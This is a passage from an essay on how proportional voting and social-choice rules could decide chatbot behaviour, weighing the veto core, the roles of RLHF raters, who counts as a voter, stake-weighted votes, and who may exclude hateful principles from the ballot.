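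A compromise policy settles in advance the conflicts that a committee would have to resolve at each prompt. But the veto core only protects people from outcomes they especially dislike. A group of 5% of people can block a policy only if they prefer more than 95% of the alternatives to that policy. The group isn't guaranteed ever to get a reply it likes, whereas a slate of 20 answers could include one that represents it.

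Finding a policy in the veto core also requires far more information about people's preferences over a chatbot's behaviour than anyone has. The warehouse simulation had only 243 possible states and six actions. For single statements, Chooi and colleagues generate a sample and repeatedly ask a randomly chosen person to remove the one they like least, until one remains. The number of statements needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. But their formula requires about 10,800 statements to be 95% sure that no group could block the result, if each group has ten percentage points less veto power than its size entitles it to. People could hardly compare that many, so AI models would have to predict most of their choices.

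In tests on opinions that ChatGPT generated for invented people, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze rule could pick statements far from the veto core. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground came close to the core, but did significantly worse when the model wasn't properly tuned to the population.

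## Whether influence should be proportional at all

If votes were complete and honest and a perfect rule counted them, each group would get its proportional share of influence over an AI system. Whether a group should have that share is a moral question. The argument that it should has four premises.

1. People's reported preferences are the right basis for deciding how an AI system behaves.
2. We know which people count.
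3. A group's influence should match its share of those people.
4. This holds for every view with enough supporters, whatever the view is.

Law and custom have already settled most of these points for parliamentary elections, but a developer who asks the public about a chatbot has to settle them first.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and a person's preferences can change over time or differ between contexts. A preference is therefore evidence, sometimes poor evidence, of what someone values.

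In one example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a decent measure of what they would enjoy, but not of what they would think right after considering the stories' authors. RLHF ratings don't directly measure even enjoyment, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would like to receive it. If most raters don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their pooled ratings will probably repeat those tropes, even if none of the raters wants that.

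A proportional rule would hardly help. Suppose five raters in a hundred recognise the trope. If they are right, they should decide every case. But with five seats to fill, they make up only a quarter of the quota for one seat, and in a series of decisions they could claim only one in twenty.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people concerned negotiate norms suited to each AI system's role, and align the system with those norms. An assistant might have to help its user without harming others, while a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. They call this approach contractualist, after moral theories that justify rules by whether people could agree to them, or could not reasonably reject them.

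Defenders of voting have a good reply to much of this. Adding up preferences requires a common scale for people's gains and losses, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt exists. Approval rules don't need one, because they count each approved winner equally for everyone as a convention about fairness. People can also vote on norms instead of answers, including the norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want them to negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure for making a decision from the standard the decision should meet, so they could accept a proportional vote as a procedure if it tended to produce norms that people can justify to each other.

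The reply doesn't address the fact that a ballot has no room for reasons. A vote from someone who misread the question counts as much as a considered one, and an objection that would have persuaded everybody carries only the weight of the few people who thought of it. Discussion before the vote helps, so the premise is easier to defend for considered votes on principles than for quick comparisons between two answers.

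### What raters are there to do

Whether groups that disagree should get proportional shares of influence also depends on why the developer consults people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because they represent the population, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

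The examples below are Coyne's, and the last column applies the distinction to proportional rules.

| Role | Example | What disagreement means | Case for proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Some raters have misjudged what the designers want | None |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Some raters are wrong | None |
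| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat an offensive word from a popular song? | People differ, and the developer wants to know how many | For choosing the sample, but not necessarily for the decision |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | People disagree about what to do | Possible |

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, is an example of the first role. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if raters are there to imitate the designers, but it would defeat the purpose of a panel with authority. Suppose 60 of 100 raters agree with the company on 80% of test questions and the other 40 on only 70%. The cut-off removes those 40, so a proportional rule would represent only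 the 60 who agree most with the company.

On questions of fact, proportional shares do worse than a majority vote. If 101 raters judge whether a dose is correct, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Giving each answer as often as raters choose it would be right only 60% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why a majority of such raters usually does better than any one of them. Asking a pharmacist may be more accurate than either method. The majority's real advantage may also be much smaller, because raters who all learned the same mistake from the same website aren't independent.

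Coyne argues that a panel gathering evidence about harm needs diversity more than proportion, because people often can't foresee how an answer would hurt someone in a position they have never been in. A panel checking travel advice, for example, should include wheelchair users whether they make up 1% or 10% of the population. It should also act on the problems they notice, regardless of how many other members notice them.

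A representative sample is the right way to measure what a community thinks, but it doesn't determine what to do with the result. If 40% of people find a word offensive, it doesn't follow that a model should use the word in 60% of its replies. A developer might reasonably avoid a word that offends 10% of people.

The remaining possibility is authority, for which Coyne sets demanding conditions. The raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must in some way agree to be bound by them. Coyne also thinks that companies' property rights and their interest in how their models talk give them a strong claim to decide matters of style. If so, the raters who want emojis have no moral claim to 40% of the replies, although a company that wants to please its customers may still give them that share.

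Some questions don't fit neatly into one role. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but assigns the choice to raters with authority because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Suppose 30% of a representative panel wants the model to refuse. If a proportional rule divided up the replies, the model would tell seven users in ten who won and refuse to tell the other three. It is hard to see who would gain. The panel may well have the authority to decide whether the model discusses elections, but that doesn't make it sensible to divide the replies in proportion to the panel's votes.

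### Whose votes count

The outcome in the copyrighted stories example also depends heavily on who is on the list of voters. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 users want it to write such stories and ten, who are authors, want a principle against it. With five seats to fill, the quota is 20, so the authors can't claim a seat. Now suppose the list also includes 40 authors who never use the chatbot but whose work it copies. With 140 voters, the quota is 28, so the 50 authors can claim a seat, even though the voting rule is the same and nobody has changed their mind. Every condition of proportionality takes the list of voters as given, so we can't use these conditions to decide which list is right.

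Counting only users leaves out people who suffer from what others do with the system. Counting the citizens of one country has the advantage that the law already defines who they are, but people in many countries use the same chatbots, and the company's home country has no obvious right to decide for the others. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect. Political philosophers call this the all-affected principle, and for a popular general-purpose chatbot, the affected group might include most people alive.

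Some of those with interests at stake can't vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might have to act for small children and animals. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving the power of those who can't represent themselves to the trustees most likely to judge their interests correctly. A child could have different trustees for different subjects, so parents wouldn't automatically get extra votes on everything. For future generations, Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour relying on the electorate as a whole.

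A rule that gives groups influence in proportion to their size is hard to apply to trustees. If every farm animal, or every person who may ever be born, counted as one voter, their trustees might easily outvote everyone now alive. To avoid this, the organisers have to leave out some of those affected or give them less than a full vote, and either way something other than group size determines influence.

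Even among adults, equal votes look odd when the list is this long. One person may depend on a chatbot for medical advice, while another is affected only because it once got their name wrong. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a vote should match how much the decision affects the voter. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who don't. All three proposals fail two to one under equal votes but pass under weighted votes, so everyone gets their way on the issue that matters most to them.

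Goodin and Tanasoca, whose rival view Angell and Huseby criticise, would give everyone the same total voting power to divide between decisions as they choose. The result could be the same here, because each person can put nearly all their power behind their own proposal. The Method of Equal Shares similarly gives every voter the same starting budget, but the rule, not the voter, determines what it is spent on.

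The two views lead to different results when some people have more at stake overall. Someone who runs a business on a chatbot may have an interest in a hundred decisions about it, while a casual user may have an interest in two. Angell and Huseby would give the business owner more power in total, but Goodin and Tanasoca would not.

An obvious objection to weighting people's votes by their stakes is that rich people would gain the most power. Angell and Huseby reply that having more money at stake doesn't mean having a stronger interest, that many other people may have strong interests on the opposite side, and that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones. A company that weighted votes this way would have to measure how its decisions affect people's lives. It could most easily measure how much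 people use its product or pay for it, but that is probably the worst guide to those effects.

Splitting the population into groups that each decide about their own setting avoids some of these problems. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies hold together through ways of settling conflicts, even though their members' values differ. They suspect that aiming for alignment may let one group impose its values on others. What counts as appropriate also depends on the setting. A writing assistant for a fantasy game, for example, can describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. If the players decide about the game and the parents and teachers decide about the kindergarten, fewer decisions require dividing influence among everyone.

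Conitzer and colleagues point out drawbacks of building several AI systems. Doing so may divide people unnecessarily, a national government may need one system for everybody, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. Whoever draws the boundaries between the populations also influences the results, as with electoral districts.

### Numbers, stakes and the worst off

If the list of voters is settled and the question is theirs to decide, majority rule is still the usual way to resolve a disagreement. Coyne notes that it is often thought to give even the losers a reason to comply, particularly if they vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. The forty people who like emojis have no such chances, because the same sixty outvote them on all 100 prompts. This is probably the best argument for proportional shares, since it appeals to people who already believe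 in majority rule. But it doesn't support them when each prompt divides people along different lines, because everyone would then often win under majority rule, and sharing out the decisions would lower total satisfaction for little benefit.

The negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour need everyone's agreement, so group size matters much less. When people don't agree, the researchers suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, and letting each party run its own AI system where this does little harm to others. Where it does more harm, they hope the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

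But somebody has to judge what people would agree on, and real negotiations favour whoever is content without a deal. If a chatbot writes plain text until everyone agrees on something else, the sixty who prefer it have no reason to give anything up. Negotiators therefore need a fair fallback for when they can't agree, and a proportional share is a plausible one.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would replace equal power with power in proportion to people's stakes. A stake is the difference the decision makes to how well someone's life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough. Equal votes are then a special case, suitable for general elections, where everyone's stakes are roughly similar. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the well-being of 80 students by one point each and raises the well-being of the other 20 by ten points each. An equal vote goes 80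 to 20 against mentioning it, but a vote weighted by stakes goes 200 to 80 in favour.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about votes weighted by each person's stake in the outcome. Let I(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a function that counts each further gain for less, so that gains for badly off people count for more. In a vote between x and y, each person's weight is the gap between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the higher total of f(I), summed over everyone, always wins.

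The theorem holds because the side with the greater total weight wins, and the weights are the voters' gains and losses, so the winners' gains must exceed the losers' losses. It also rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each winner has a higher total than the option it beats.

This is a weighted majority vote, and whether it gives a minority its share depends on f. Suppose each of the sixty gets a benefit of 1 − e and each of the forty a benefit of e, where e is the fraction of replies with emojis. In the last column of the table, the forty instead find it hard to judge the tone of plain text, so emojis are worth three times as much to them and their benefit is 3e.

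| What the rule maximises | Replies with emojis, equal stakes | Replies with emojis, triple stakes for the forty |
|---|---|---|
| The total benefit | 0% | 100% |
| The total of the logarithms of the benefits | 40% | 40% |
| The benefit of the worst-off person | 50% | 25% |

With logarithms, the total is 60 log(1 − e) + 40 log(e), which is highest when 60/(1 − e) = 40/e, or e = 0.4. In a weighted vote between 40% and 20% emojis, each of the forty has a weight of log(0.4/0.2), about 0.69, and each of the sixty has a weight of log(0.8/0.6), about 0.29, so the forty win by 27.7 to 17.3. So one particular degree of priority for the worse off, between none and absolute, produces exact proportionality.

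Tripling the benefit to the forty only adds a constant to the sum of the logarithms, so it doesn't change the best policy. A developer can therefore use the middle row without comparing how much a reply is worth to different people, a comparison that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distrust. But the rule therefore also ignores differences in stakes. It would have the chatbot mention the Pell Grant in 20% of the relevant replies, because 20% of the students want it to, even though each of them has ten times as much at stake as the others. A developer with good evidence that stakes differ has a reason to depart from head counts. A developer without such evidence has a reason to use them, because they are harder to manipulate than claims about who needs what.

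Angell and Huseby object to letting f influence the weights. They think a vote should count according to how much the decision affects the voter, and that helping the worse off is important but separate from who should have power.

The bottom row gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. The more the forty benefit from each emoji, the fewer they get, because fewer are needed to bring them level with the sixty. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest consulting the people most directly at risk, or even giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. That seems right when one person risks serious harm and the others would lose only a convenience. But applied to every decision, it would let a single person who hates emojis overrule any number of people who mildly like them.

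Philosophers' arguments about these rules don't show which of them other people would accept. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) tests people's intuitions about compromises between groups of different sizes, and compares the sum of utilities with the Nash product, which multiplies them. Maximising the product of utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so these are the rules in the first two rows of the table. A preference for the Nash product would support proportional shares, at least where a policy can be a mixture. It would be weaker evidence about a committee of principles, or about what people think of a rule after losing under it.

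### A group that wants to demean another

None of these comparisons takes account of what a group wants. Suppose that in an election with 100 voters and five seats, twenty people approve only the principle that the model should tell jokes demeaning an ethnic minority. They make up a full quota, so justified representation, the weakest of the conditions, requires the principle to win a seat, however strongly the other eighty people object. A majority vote would reject it 80 to 20.

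So a proportional rule can protect a minority less than majority rule does. Majority rule isn't reliable either, because the principle would pass if sixty people supported it.

One defence of proportionality is that a view can have a share of the slate without having a share of the model's behaviour. A chatbot that summarises opinions on immigration, for example, can report that a fifth of people hold a hostile view without insulting anyone itself. But this defence doesn't apply to principles the model has to follow.

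Another defence, from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, derives both rights and democracy from the principle that people should have influence in proportion to their stakes. Nobody else should decide what I believe, where I live or whether someone may beat me, because only I have a stake in these matters. When my actions may harm others, they have a stake too, which is why rights have limits. On this view, the minority should prevail because it has far more to lose than the others have to gain. Suppose the jokes would make each of the minority's five members ten points worse off and each of the twenty supporters one point better off. Weighted by stakes, the vote goes 50 to 20 against the jokes.

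But that protection depends on the number of supporters. With sixty, the vote goes 60 to 50 in favour. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could answer that enjoying another person's humiliation is no part of a flourishing life, so the supporters have no stake. This is plausible and fits their refusal to define interests purely as preferences, but it requires somebody to judge what the supporters want before counting any votes. In practice, that is hard to distinguish from giving the minority a right that no vote can override.

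Angell and Huseby explicitly limit weighted voting with a more basic idea of equal moral worth, which forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others except in extreme cases. The organisers of a vote could apply this idea by removing the twenty's principle from the pool beforehand. The committee could still be proportional, because the conditions of proportionality apply only to candidates in the pool, and a committee that meets core+ exists for any pool with enough candidates. The twenty could still vote and claim a seat for anything else they agree on.

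This reply seems right to the extent that it replaces the fourth premise with the narrower premise that every permissible view with enough supporters deserves a share of influence. Which views are permissible has to depend on how acting on them would affect people, not on how unusual they are. Outlier removal, for example, would discard a harmless eccentric view held by 5% of people and keep a hateful one held by 40%.

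### Who sets the limits

Whoever removes candidates has power over the result. In the running example, someone who removed all the principles on privacy and child protection as "too restrictive" would leave only A1 to A5. A committee of those five principles would then meet every condition of proportionality, even though forty of the hundred voters approve none of them.

The developer could set the limits on what people may vote for. Coyne sees an advantage in keeping decisions with the company, because somebody remains responsible when the model does harm. The disadvantage is that a few unelected people would limit everyone else's choices.

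A developer can borrow limits from a more widely accepted source. Caputo notes that AI researchers have used legal documents such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights to guide their models. But such a document doesn't settle whether a particular joke attacks people's dignity. Whoever interprets it, whether a court, the company or the model, still makes much of the decision, and Caputo asks whose values should guide the interpretation.

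Putting the limits to a vote again raises the question of whether influence should be proportional. Under a proportional rule, twenty people out of a hundred who wanted to permit demeaning jokes could claim a fifth of the limits, and a limit with exceptions for everyone who wants to break it is useless. Under simple majority rule, the majority could remove any minority's protection. Requiring a large majority to change the limits makes them more stable, but it protects bad limits as firmly as good ones, so it matters a great deal who writes the first version.

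The people at risk could also have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this for copyright holders, who could refuse to let a model copy their work even if most users want it to. Members of an ethnic minority could likewise block jokes that demean them. Such a veto uses their knowledge well, but it needs a test of which objections are reasonable. A religious group might claim that criticism of its teaching on homosexuality demeans believers, while gay users might claim that the teaching demeans them. If both had unrestricted vetoes, the chatbot could neither explain the teaching nor report the criticism.

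Courts and legislatures already set limits of this kind when they define harassment and discrimination, and they have procedures for appeals. They are probably the best available source of limits within a single country. But their definitions differ between countries, and some governments persecute minorities, so a company that operates worldwide can't simply follow local law everywhere.

Whoever sets the limits, the organisers can publish which candidates they removed and why before anyone votes. The vote still decides a great deal if the list of removals is short and concerns serious harm to people, but much less if the organisers have removed half the pool. In that case, the company shouldn't present the result as the public's choice. Coyne warns of what might be called "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that others made the decisions while it keeps much of the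 control, so that those others appear to be to blame for any harm.
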